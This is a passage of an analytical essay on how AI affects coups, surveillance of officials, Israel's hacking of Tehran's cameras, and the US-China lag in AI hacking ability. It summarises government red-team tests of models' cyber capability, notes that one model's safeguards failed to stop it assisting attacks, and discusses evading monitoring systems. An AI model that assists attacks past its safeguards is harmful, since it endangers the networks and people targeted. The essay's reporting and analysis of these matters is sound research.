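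After the seizure, a faction that rents frontier AI from abroad can lose access to it whenever the company or the company's government withdraws the service. The faction could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but its opponents could use the same model.

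## Rulers against their own officials and officers

Coups that depend on advanced AI are still hypothetical, but insiders without AI have removed many rulers. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* lists 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process such as an election, and identifies how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share (rounded) |
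|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed them | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by an insider a coup, even if no soldiers took part, so the 205 coups include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964. The table counts only successful removals. Crowds may have removed few dictators because police and troops usually stopped them, which requires troops willing to do so. In December 1989 a rally in Bucharest turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and he fell within days because the army refused to keep using force. Svolik cites this as a popular uprising, although it succeeded only with the army's help.

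No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and the dictator's allies. In Svolik's account, only the threat of removal stops a dictator from taking more power at the allies' expense. Each side has to guess what the other is planning, and a wrong guess can start a confrontation that neither wanted.

### Why officers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why some coups succeed and others fail by treating them as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. According to a review in War on the Rocks, he rejects the common views that coups resemble battles or violent elections. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that officers mainly want to avoid a civil war, so they try to work out which side the rest of the army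 will support.

Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 4, through prison or worse, by joining one that fails. Staying loyal costs the officer 1 if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. If q is the chance of success, joining is better when

q − 4(1 − q) > −q, or q > 2/3.

Officers will all stay loyal during a coup if they expect one another to, and will all join it if they expect that instead, so the same army, with the same weapons and the same opinion of the president, could make the coup fail or succeed.

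Plotters therefore have to make officers believe that everyone else already supports them. Singh told WNYC Studios that a coup has to appear inevitable, and that plotters achieve this by seizing the main television and radio stations and shutting down the rest. A broadcast works better than private messages because each officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. The government can also use a broadcast to make the coup look hopeless.

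### Turkey, 15 July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) records that the plotters had more than 8,000 troops, about 70 aircraft and 246 armoured vehicles. They bombed parliament and took the chief of the general staff hostage. More than 250 people died.

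The plotters had to start in a hurry because someone had discovered the plot, according to Al-Monitor (2016). Bellingcat, which investigates events from public evidence, reconstructed the night in Istanbul from some of the officers' WhatsApp messages.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:45 | Soldiers block the Bosphorus bridges |
| 23:01 | The prime minister calls the events an attempted uprising |
| 00:05 | Soldiers force a presenter on state television to read their declaration |
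| About 00:26 | Erdoğan speaks on CNN Türk, a private channel, and asks people to go into the streets |
| 01:06 | A statement appears in which the commander of the First Army calls the plotters a small faction |
| 03:21 | Soldiers force CNN Türk off the air |

Erdoğan spoke through FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app. Plotters in earlier Turkish coups had only the state broadcaster to deal with, but this time private channels carried live appeals to resist. One colonel wrote that the private stations "must be silenced", but soldiers reached CNN Türk only about three hours after Erdoğan spoke. By then crowds had surrounded many of the units, reinforcements had failed to arrive, and some troops the plotters had counted on were working against them.

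According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, Turkey's 2016 coup attempt failed because the plotters had a military plan but no political or communications plan. The plotters also failed to capture Erdoğan, whose hotel they attacked, and the commander of the First Army. Matthews (2025) studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that capturing the leader made success significantly more likely. The effects of broadcasts and capture are hard to separate, because a captured president cannot call a television station.

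Erdoğan's side did not need AI to win the contest over communications during Turkey's 2016 coup attempt. It won with a phone and a private television channel, because the plotters had not shut the channel down in time.

### The list of ByLock users

The Turkish government had been gathering information about its suspected enemies for months before the coup. It blamed the coup on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States, who denied any connection. Officials believed that his followers communicated through ByLock, a little-known messaging app, and in early 2016 the national intelligence agency gained access to the app's main server in Lithuania.

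This took little skill, judging by Reuters' *Amateur messaging app helped to map Turkish coup*. Experts who examined the app found that it sent users' security keys and passwords to the server unencrypted, so anyone who broke into the server could read the messages. By mapping who contacted whom, the agency identified nearly 40,000 people, including 600 in the military. A Turkish official told Reuters that the network had stopped using ByLock before the coup and had not planned the coup on it. The plotters' WhatsApp messages were much harder to intercept, but the police could read them on the phones of arrested officers.

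Yetkin (2016), in *Turkish intelligence unveils secret codes used before coup attempt*, reports that an engineer in police intelligence who worked for the network obtained the agency's secret list of names. The network concluded that the 600 military suspects would lose their posts at a meeting at the end of July, and the plotters may have brought the coup forward for that reason. Yetkin's sources are Turkish officials, so this is one side's account, but it fits the timing of the coup.

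It also fits the officers' incentives. In the earlier example, an officer who stayed loyal lost nothing if the coup failed. Suppose the officer now expects dismissal and arrest in any case, at a cost of 3, unless the coup succeeds. Joining is then better when

q − 4(1 − q) > −q − 3(1 − q), or q > 1/3.

Surveillance that identifies disloyal officers can provoke a coup if those officers find out before the government acts, because an officer who knows he has been identified needs only half as much confidence in a coup's success as before to join one. The government needed to act on its list before the network could respond.

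After the coup failed, the government used the ByLock data in a purge. A single decree dismissed 50,875 civil servants. But the data were far from accurate. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the official number of users fell from 215,000 in August 2016 to 102,000 in June 2017. That December, the authorities admitted that they had wrongly identified more than 11,000 people, over 1,000 of whom they had already detained. Boston Review describes a man who was listed because he had used a prayer-time app.

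In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkish courts had treated use of ByLock as almost automatic proof of membership of a terrorist organisation, in breach of the rule against punishment without law. About 8,500 similar applications were waiting, according to the court's press release, *Grand Chamber judgment Yuksel Yalcinkaya v. Turkiye* (2023). The errors ruined lives but did the government little immediate harm. A ruler who has just survived a coup may fear leaving a plotter in place much more than wrongly dismissing a teacher.

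### Zero Trust

China has tried to use AI to watch its own officials. *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019) describes Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. It could search more than 150 protected government databases. It looked for sudden increases in an official's savings, or for a new car or a bid for a government contract in the name of a relative or friend. It estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if the result passed a set level. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had built the road it had received money for.

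Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Over roughly the same period, the Party and state disciplined more than 1.4 million people, so the system accounted for about 0.6% of the total. It ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of China's administrative area. Its share of cases was therefore roughly in proportion to its share of territory, and the figures do not show that it found more corruption than ordinary investigators would have.

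The researchers chose poor places far from the centres of power to avoid provoking large-scale resistance among officials, but they met resistance anyway. Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, stopped using the system, and a disciplinary official elsewhere in the province who still used it spoke of "enormous pressure". The researchers told the South China Morning Post, which published the report, that some governments might not feel comfortable with the new technology. Officials also pointed out that no law authorised a machine to search sensitive databases. One real defect was that the system could not explain how it had reached a conclusion, so staff had to check each case. But investigators can work with an unexplained lead, and the system's leads usually turned out to be right.

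Zero Trust was good enough to catch officials, but it depended on them for data. In some places the county government could also switch it off, which residents of a Chinese city cannot do to the cameras that watch them.

The Party has since continued with narrower tools. In January 2025 Xi Jinping called for a larger anti-corruption toolbox, and the Party's disciplinary commission stressed the use of big data. In early 2026 eight government agencies issued guidelines for using AI to check public tenders for signs of rigged bids and to supervise the committees that review them, according to Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. State television has publicised a case in Zhejiang province in which software flagged several tenders and investigators then found that an administrator, Feng Jiang, had taken bribes. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in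 prison.

These tools examine official transactions rather than the family bank accounts that Zero Trust searched, so officials may accept them more readily. In the newsletter essay *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, Xiong presents Zhejiang's monitoring as proof that AI can restrain the powerful as well as ordinary citizens. The monitoring does restrain middle-ranking officials, but neither the essay nor the guidelines describe software that monitors the leaders who give the orders. None of the reported cases involves a plot against the leadership, and even a good detector of rigged tenders may be useless against plotting officers who take no bribes.

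### Rival forces and spies

Rulers have protected themselves from insiders since long before they had software, using methods known as *coup-proofing*. They rotate commanders to keep them from building a personal following, and they spy on officers. They also create security forces, such as presidential guards and armed police, that report to them outside the military chain of command, a method scholars call *counterbalancing*.

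*6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) describes the evidence in De Bruin's book on counterbalancing, which covers security forces in 110 countries over fifty years and finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) also examined 16 cases and concluded that rival forces work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. A presidential guard expects a new ruler to disband it, so it may fight even if it thinks the coup will probably succeed. This qualifies Singh's account, because such soldiers do not simply join the likely winner. Matthews found that guards also substantially reduce the chance that plotters capture the ruler.

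Counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports De Bruin's finding that the risk of an attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new rival force. The increase is clear for popular militias and intelligence services, but not for presidential guards or militarised police. De Bruin accepts that she cannot rule out that the risk rises because rulers create these forces when they already expect a coup. Rival forces also make an attempt more likely to grow into a civil war.

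### What AI monitoring would change

AI could make it much cheaper to spy on officers. Suppose each person in a plot independently has a chance r of giving it away, through an odd phone call, a meeting or a bank transfer. A plot with n members then stays secret with probability (1 − r)^n. Suppose also that a plot that stays secret succeeds 95% of the time, which is generous, since only about half of real attempts succeed. If discovery means failure, the overall chance of success is 0.95(1 − r)^n.

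| Chance that each plotter gives the plot away | 12 plotters | 30 plotters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 70% |
| 2% | 75% | 52% |
| 5% | 51% | 20% |

The officer in the first example joins only if the chance of success is above 67%. When r is 1%, a plot of 30 can recruit that officer. When r is 2%, a plot of 30 cannot, but a plot of 12 can. When r is 5%, neither can. So a small improvement in monitoring can stop a large plot. Plotters can respond by recruiting fewer people in advance, but they then have to persuade more of the army on the night of the coup, which makes the television stations even more important.

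False alarms are also less of a problem than with a whole city. Software that wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag only about five among 5,000 senior officers, few enough for a security service to investigate thoroughly. But the software would have few past plots to learn from, and officers know how to avoid surveillance. If they leave their phones at home and meet on a hunting trip, r falls again. The Turkish network switched to another app, Eagle, after it learned of the ByLock breach, and the agency had not broken Eagle by July.

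Watching citizens also helps protect a ruler from insiders. In the model from *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, members of the elite learn what the public thinks from a protest, and they can coordinate more easily because each knows the others have seen it. Facial recognition that prevents a march would deprive them of that signal.

If monitoring works, it could remove the main restraint on the ruler. Svolik argues that committees such as China's Politburo Standing Committee help dictators and their allies share power because each side can see whether the other is keeping to the rules. AI that reports only to the ruler would let the ruler see what the allies are doing without letting them see what the ruler is doing. The allies could then no longer credibly threaten to remove the ruler. Svolik notes that dictators in this position fall in other ways, as when a foreign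 army overthrew Saddam Hussein and an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi.

A ruler might also use AI to replace insiders instead of watching them. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) suggests that the AI industry may give Xi new allies who owe their success to him, which would make him depend less on the established elite. Kaire adds that nobody yet knows how far this has gone.

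### Who watches the people who run it

Whoever runs the monitoring system learns who is disloyal and can hide their own disloyalty. In the formula, r would be close to zero for the head of the system and for anyone that person protected. A hostile spy chief could recruit the officers the software had identified as unhappy and have loyal commanders arrested on false evidence. The head of the KGB was among the plotters in Moscow in August 1991, although his job included detecting such plots.

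Turkey's monitoring bodies were part of the struggle. Yetkin reports that experts found a spy program in the telecommunications board's software that was sending a copy of every document the board received from the police and the intelligence agency to an address in the United States. The government shut down the board's operations. If his sources are right, the engineer who leaked the ByLock list damaged the government's plans more than any encryption could have.

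A ruler could divide the work between two monitoring agencies and have each watch the other. This would be a form of counterbalancing, and De Bruin's finding about new intelligence services suggests that it might provoke the people it was meant to control. Alternatively, AI could do the analysts' work and report straight to the ruler, leaving fewer people who could leak a list or start a plot. The ruler would then depend on the engineers who maintain the system, any of whom might secretly make it loyal to someone else, and on the AI itself, which no government can threaten, as Veitch points out.

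### A contest inside one state

No fixed level of AI capability settles a struggle between a ruler and insiders, even though it takes place inside one country. The same monitoring software could protect a ruler whose officers are careless and fail one whose officers know how it works or have a friend in the agency that runs it. If the army and the ruler's security service both get better AI, neither gains much advantage over the other. The ruler benefits from having information that the officers lack and using it before they act.

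How a country's AI compares with other countries' makes little difference. Turkey's intelligence agency did not need to be among the best in the world to read messages on an app with almost no security, and it still had not caught up with the network when the plotters acted. A president with ten-year-old software can have a large advantage over generals who have none. The exception is when a foreign government lends its own tools to one faction.

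Coup-proofing does, however, affect a country's strength abroad. De Bruin told Hamilton College that counterbalancing can make an army less effective, because it divides the state's forces among competing organisations. If AI monitoring let a ruler trust a single army, the country might fight better. But if the generals found a way around the monitoring, they would have the whole army on their side and no rival force to stop them.

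## Tehran's hacked cameras: a stronger state inside a weaker state's surveillance

A ruler who watches citizens and officers through cameras and phone networks also has to keep other governments out of those systems. Iran's rulers failed to do this. On 28 February 2026, seven weeks after their forces had driven the January protesters off the streets with gunfire, Israeli jets killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in central Tehran in the opening strike of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Israeli intelligence had tracked Khamenei's circle partly through the city's traffic cameras.

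### What Israel could see

The Financial Times published the first detailed account, which appears in The Irish Times as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending encrypted footage to servers in Israel. One camera near the compound showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Algorithms helped compile a file on each guard, with an address, working hours, route to work and the official the guard usually protected. Israel could then learn about the officials by watching the people around them, who took less care to hide.

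The cameras were one of hundreds of intelligence sources. Israel had also penetrated the mobile phone networks, and on the day of the strike it disrupted about a dozen phone towers so that anyone calling to warn the guards would get a busy signal. Both of the paper's sources said the CIA had something more concrete, a human informant.

Later reports said Israel had access to more than cameras. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, Israeli officials listed payment platforms, police and Revolutionary Guards databases, and the hubs that route Iran's internet traffic. Some of the databases covered sites where leaders planned to shelter during an attack or uprising. The officials also described recruits inside the regime and a new, classified AI platform that searched all this material for clues to the leaders' movements. A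 CNN report republished by ABC15 describes an AI-powered system that turned images, intercepted messages, satellite pictures and informants' reports into map coordinates. A team of people checked its recommendations.

*Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, an Associated Press investigation (Kang and Mednick, 2026), cites two sources who confirmed that hacked cameras had contributed. One gave details so close to those in the Financial Times that the two news organisations may have spoken to the same person, in which case the AP investigation adds less independent confirmation than it seems to.

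### What remains unconfirmed

All of these accounts rely on anonymous sources. The CIA declined to comment, and the Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press. Israeli officials may have reason to emphasize the role of technology, since doing so frightens Iran's surviving leaders and draws attention away from any spies still in place.

The accounts also disagree about timing. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the allies had planned to strike on Friday night but waited until Saturday morning because the CIA had learned where Khamenei would be. Kang and Mednick's source said that the allies brought the attack forward, and officials cited in the Philadelphia Inquirer said that Iran had moved its meeting from the evening to the morning. The reports agree that the allies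 timed the strike to the meeting, but nobody has shown how much each source of intelligence contributed to locating it.

Earlier Iranian statements support part of the story. Hackers published footage from Tehran's Evin prison in 2021, and in 2022 another group claimed to have broken into more than 5,000 cameras around the city. According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used Tehran's cameras in the 12-day war of June 2025 to find a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council and bomb it, injuring President Masoud Pezeshkian. That September Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of parliament, said publicly that all the cameras at the city's intersections were in Israel's hands. Khamenei nevertheless met his advisers above ground five months later.

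### How much of it was AI

AI's most plausible contribution was to make an enormous amount of footage usable. A city with 10,000 cameras would produce 240,000 hours of video a day. An analyst watching four feeds at once for eight hours would cover 32 of those hours, so watching everything would take 7,500 analysts every day. Software can now search video for a described event, such as one man handing another a bag, while older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), another reprint from the Financial Times, dates the first reported tools of this kind to around 2023.

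But the camera by the guards' parking spaces produced only 24 hours of video a day, which three people could have watched in shifts. AI may have picked that camera out of thousands, or matched a car to its owner, but number-plate reading is a mature technology and a patient analyst could have done the rest. The informant's report of the meeting required no AI.

The best evidence that AI mattered is a comparison with Iran, which hacked cameras in Israel. People familiar with those hacks told the Financial Times that the hacks were of limited use because Iran could not process the continuous stream of images. The comparison is imperfect, since Israel also had aircraft over Tehran and a large network of informants. But it suggests that access to cameras is much less useful without the means to search the footage.

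Much of Israel's advantage came from years of work and from Iran's poor security. In 2001, Prime Minister Ariel Sharon told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, to make Iran its priority. Sanctions make it hard for Iran to get up-to-date equipment, and many of its computers run pirated software. The security researcher Paul Marrapese told Kang and Mednick that a scan this year found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds worldwide, almost 2,000 of them in Iran. Government cameras are usually on closed networks, which are harder to enter, though one disloyal employee can let an intruder in. Another researcher, Matt Brown, explains in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* that cameras on these networks often need no password, because the designers assumed that no intruder would get that far.

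Khamenei's choice not to shelter in a bunker may have mattered most. According to one of the Financial Times's sources, he had two that Israel's bombs could not reach, so Israel could not have killed him there however good its analysis was. Analysis also fell short in the hunt for Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza. Israel and its allies put vast resources into finding him, including software that tried to recognize his walk, but Israeli soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter.

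Israel might well have killed Khamenei without AI, given the informant, the phone networks and one well-placed camera. Without it, Israel would have had much more trouble finding the more than 250 other senior officials it says it killed in the following weeks, because it had to track hundreds of people who were by then trying to hide.

### The same cameras at home and abroad

Tehran's cameras were good enough for their original purpose. Those in the subway use facial recognition to find women who do not wear the compulsory headscarf, and the cameras may also have helped the police trace protesters in January. Israel's access to the network did not make the cameras less effective for these uses.

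The police just need their capability, C, to reach the threshold T, but the government can keep the footage private only if the skill of its network's defenders, D, exceeds that of the intruders, A. If T is 40 and both C and D are 50, the government can identify marchers and keep out an amateur hacker with a skill of 45, but not a foreign intelligence agency with a skill of 80. If both governments double their skill, Iran's police have far more capability than they need, but Israel can still break into the network.

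The danger can also grow without any change in the cameras or their defences. Footage that Israel could collect but not search in 2021 became more useful once Israeli software improved. Iran would have had to close the network before then, because it could not take back years of recordings.

Israel also used the cameras against the people who carry out repression. When protests began in December 2025, the Iranian government installed new cameras to monitor the crowds, and a regional official told the Financial Times that Israel hacked them in real time. The footage helped Israel identify members of the Basij militia. When the Basij set up checkpoints in March, Israel could recognise them even though many had stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets. A government that relies on tens of thousands of men to control crowds has reason to worry if filming those crowds exposes the men to air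 strikes.

Iran's internet controls created a similar weakness. The government had forced the country's traffic through a few central hubs so that it could cut off the public quickly, as it did in January. Officials, guards and their relatives used the same hubs, so an intruder there could read their messages along with everyone else's.

However, a country does not always need a lead in capability to get into another country's cameras. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) attributes attempts to break into cameras in Israel, Cyprus, Lebanon and four Gulf states to Iranian hackers, who tried to exploit known flaws that manufacturers had already patched. In June 2025 Iran reportedly took over a street camera facing Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science just before a missile hit the institute. For that, Iran needed only one working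 camera that faced the building and had a careless owner.

Software for searching footage is also becoming easier to buy. Conntour, a Tel Aviv company with 15 employees, sells to both Israeli intelligence and Singapore's home affairs ministry, and Chinese procurement records show investment in similar systems. If such tools spread as face matching did, Iran could search the footage it steals, and the contest would depend on which state could break into the other's networks.

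### Four other ways in

Relying on a foreign supplier gives outsiders another way into a camera network. SlashGear's *The Tech Of The Iran War* reports that Pakistan gained access to live footage from cameras at sensitive Indian sites during the countries' 2025 conflict, and that India then began a crackdown on Chinese-made cameras. India set 1 April 2026 as the deadline for its ban. The manufacturers may have had no part in the breach, but a buyer who cannot inspect or repair imported equipment depends on others to find its flaws. Intelligence agencies can also tamper with equipment on its way to the customer. Alexander Bortnikov, head of Russia's FSB security service, blamed "backdoors" in the software of Tehran's cameras for the deaths of Iranian officials, but gave no proof. He also warned Russia's neighbours about relying on Western technology, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Warns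 Smart Cameras Could Expose Leaders’ Locations*.

Imported language models can carry the censorship of the country that made them. The chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which became popular worldwide in January 2025, refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A foreign education ministry that built a school tutor on it would import Beijing's forbidden subjects and still have to add its own. Customers can remove the censorship by retraining an open-weight model, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025, when it published a version of DeepSeek's model that answered such questions. A government that lacks the engineers to do this, or that rents a model over the internet, has to accept the supplier's rules. An American model poses the opposite problem for a dictator, since its answers may include information the local censor forbids.

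Influence campaigns target the population directly. In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to revolt. The accounts spread an AI-generated video of an attack on Evin prison at about the time Israel bombed the prison that June. The group judged that an Israeli agency or its contractor most probably ran the network, but it found little sign that ordinary users had responded. Cheap, widely available AI can make such videos, but getting frightened people to act on them is much harder, and the Iranian government could make it harder still by cutting internet access.

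Governments also try to silence exiles whom their own police cannot arrest. *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign against Rushan Abbas, who leads the Campaign for Uyghurs in the United States. Accounts linked to the Chinese state reportedly circulated a deepfake video of her and other invented allegations. China did not need better AI than the United States to do this, because its tools were good enough and American superiority in AI does not stop someone in another country from posting a video. Harrison and Wisniak fear that AI agents will also unmask exiles who write anonymously. Relative capability would matter more there, because the outcome would depend on how well the exiles hide and whether their host countries help them.

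### What a penetrated government can do

After Khamenei's death, the Russian security services switched off parts of the camera system that protects Vladimir Putin and his closest aides. They turned it back on only after engineers had tried to isolate it from the internet. This system is separate from the nearly 300,000 cameras that watch Moscow's public, so isolating it did little to reduce the state's control over the population. Isolating the larger network would reduce that control much more, because police trace suspects across the city by linking cameras with one another and with databases of faces and addresses. Each link also gives intruders another way in. A Ukrainian hacker claims that he and others still regularly break into cameras in Moscow, even around the Kremlin.

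Leaders can also isolate themselves. Iran restricted its guards' use of phones in 2025. Israeli officials admitted that this set them back until they found that guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended. In March, Israel bombed a building in Qom where the clerics who choose the supreme leader were due to meet, but they had met online. The new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, was by then largely in hiding and made decisions only occasionally. Hiding protects a ruler from bombs but makes it harder to supervise the generals and officials who might remove him.

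Home-built systems remove the foreign supplier but leave local engineers to find the flaws. China can manage this, although a security official from one of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told the Financial Times that "there is always a way in". A poorer country's own software might not match faces well enough to be useful, and its government would then have given up a working system for protection that might fail anyway.

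The last choice is to install fewer sensors. If each camera independently has a small chance of giving an intruder access to the whole network, the chance that at least one does rises quickly with the number of cameras.

| Cameras on the network | Chance of a way in, if each camera has a 0.1% chance | Chance of a way in, if each camera has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
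| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Removing nine in ten cameras gives the same protection as making every camera ten times harder to hack, but the police lose most of their view of the city. The benefit is smaller in practice because thousands of cameras of the same model share a flaw. The police would lose almost nothing by removing only the few cameras on the streets where leaders live, but Israel had many other sources of intelligence, and those cameras also help protect the leaders from assassins on the ground.

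Dictators will probably keep the cameras and be more careful about their own movements. The network mainly endangers leaders and their security forces, who can change their habits, whereas dismantling it would weaken the state's control over everyone else. Iran could perhaps do without its cameras more easily than China could, since it ended the January protests with gunfire.

### Iran after Khamenei

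Killing Iran's leaders did not end the regime, and many of their successors were more militant. After a month of strikes, senior Israeli officials described the Iranian government as battered but stable, and no mass protests had followed. Potential protesters feared the bombs as well as the security forces. Many of the coups in Svolik's data, such as Khrushchev's removal, also replaced a leader but left the ruling party in place.

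By November 2026 the government was repressing its opponents more harshly than before the war. In The Straits Times' *US-Israeli war created ‘horrific’ situation for Iranians*, Raha Bahreini of Amnesty International said the authorities had used wartime conditions as cover and were treating peaceful dissent as support for the enemy. Pick-up trucks with machine guns patrolled the streets. *Iran uses internal exile to silence dissent as executions rise* (Ali, 2026) reports that Iran Human Rights had counted at least 41 executions of protesters since March. *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026) reports that courts had sentenced at least 121 people to death over the January protests. Courts also banished critics to remote towns. The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Narges Mohammadi received more than seven years in prison and two years of internal exile.

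Security forces broke up a Halloween gathering of several hundred young people at cafés in Tehran on 30 October and closed the cafés. UA.News' *Iran reports execution of three detained during protests*, which summarises an Al Jazeera report, adds that government supporters later set up stations on the same street. It also reports that recruits to a campaign called Janfada ("Self-sacrifice") train with weapons to serve in the Basij.

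The government's hold is weaker over women's dress. Since the protests of 2022 and 2023, more and more women in Tehran and other cities have gone out without a headscarf. Subway cameras can pick out a woman's face, but the police still have to decide whether to punish her, and a great many women now go without one.

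## The United States and China: what a lead in AI buys

Israel could follow Iran's leaders through Tehran's own cameras because it was far ahead of Iran in hacking and analysis. The gap between the United States and China is much smaller. The best American AI models lead the best Chinese ones by a matter of months, and the value of that lead depends on what each government wants to do with its AI.

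### How far apart they are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of 8 points. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the gap is also a rough measure of how far China trails the United States in AI.

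The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, made a similar comparison for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, based on GLM-5.3.

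| Ability tested | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

China's lag seems to be somewhat longer in hacking than in general capability. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested China's Kimi K3 in July and also found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

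These estimates could be wrong in either direction. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private. If so, China may be closer to the United States than its open-weight models suggest. But developers can train on questions that resemble public tests, which would make a follower look more capable than it is. The estimates also leave out models that companies use internally before release.

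A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a country that is four to seven months ahead can automate tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rival can. Newer models have since improved faster than the estimate predicted. If the doubling time fell by half, the same lead would let the country automate tasks about 3.3 to 7.9 times as long, so the gap in ability could widen even if the lag in months stayed the same.

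### Finding flaws before the other side repairs them

An undisclosed software flaw is most useful to an intelligence service before anyone else finds it. Suppose an American service's AI finds a flaw in a Chinese ministry's software on 1 March, and repairs take a month. If the ministry's AI is equally good, it finds the flaw within days, and the service has access until about the start of April. If the ministry's AI is five months behind, it finds the flaw around the start of August, and the service has access until September. An advance that brought both countries' models to this level a year sooner would change the dates but not how long the service has access.

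Even brief access to a rival's networks can bring a lasting gain. Intruders may copy years of files in one night, or install a second way in that still works after the rival fixes the first. A state that leads in AI for only a few months could therefore still be reading its rival's messages after the rival has caught up.

Anthropic had a lead of this kind in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected defenders. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. In British government tests, the model completed a long simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later round. With so few runs, chance alone could produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time, even if the model's true success rate had not changed. But a model that succeeds only three times in ten is still useful to an attacker,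 who can usually try again.

Early access gives defenders a head start, and the lag determines how long it lasts. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw. The program's maker publishes a repair, and each month 30% of the organisations still without it install it. Attackers can also learn from the repair where the flaw is, but they cannot exploit it until their own AI is good enough.

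| Months until a rival's AI can exploit the flaw | Organisations still exposed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 282 |
| 7 | 824 |
| 4 | 2,401 |

Shortening the lag from ten months to four leaves more than eight times as many organisations exposed. AISI has similarly warned that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder. Open-weight models add to the danger because nobody controls who uses them. The Decoder also reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks in the joint British and American test.

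Using a lead for defence also makes the work of the country's own spies harder. When Anthropic's partners fix a flaw in a common program, the repair protects everybody who installs it, including Chinese ministries, so American intelligence can no longer use that flaw. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. That is plausible, but the government might also have had to choose between fixing flaws and exploiting them, since China too depends on software with undiscovered flaws.

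Estimates differ on how far ahead Mythos Preview was. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, argues that the model was close to the existing trend. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best models would score 87% on a well-known software engineering test by early 2026, and Mythos scored 93%. But that test measures the ability to fix ordinary programs, and the British institute's hacking tests showed a larger jump. Either way, defenders should expect rivals to have similar models within months.

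### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a lead

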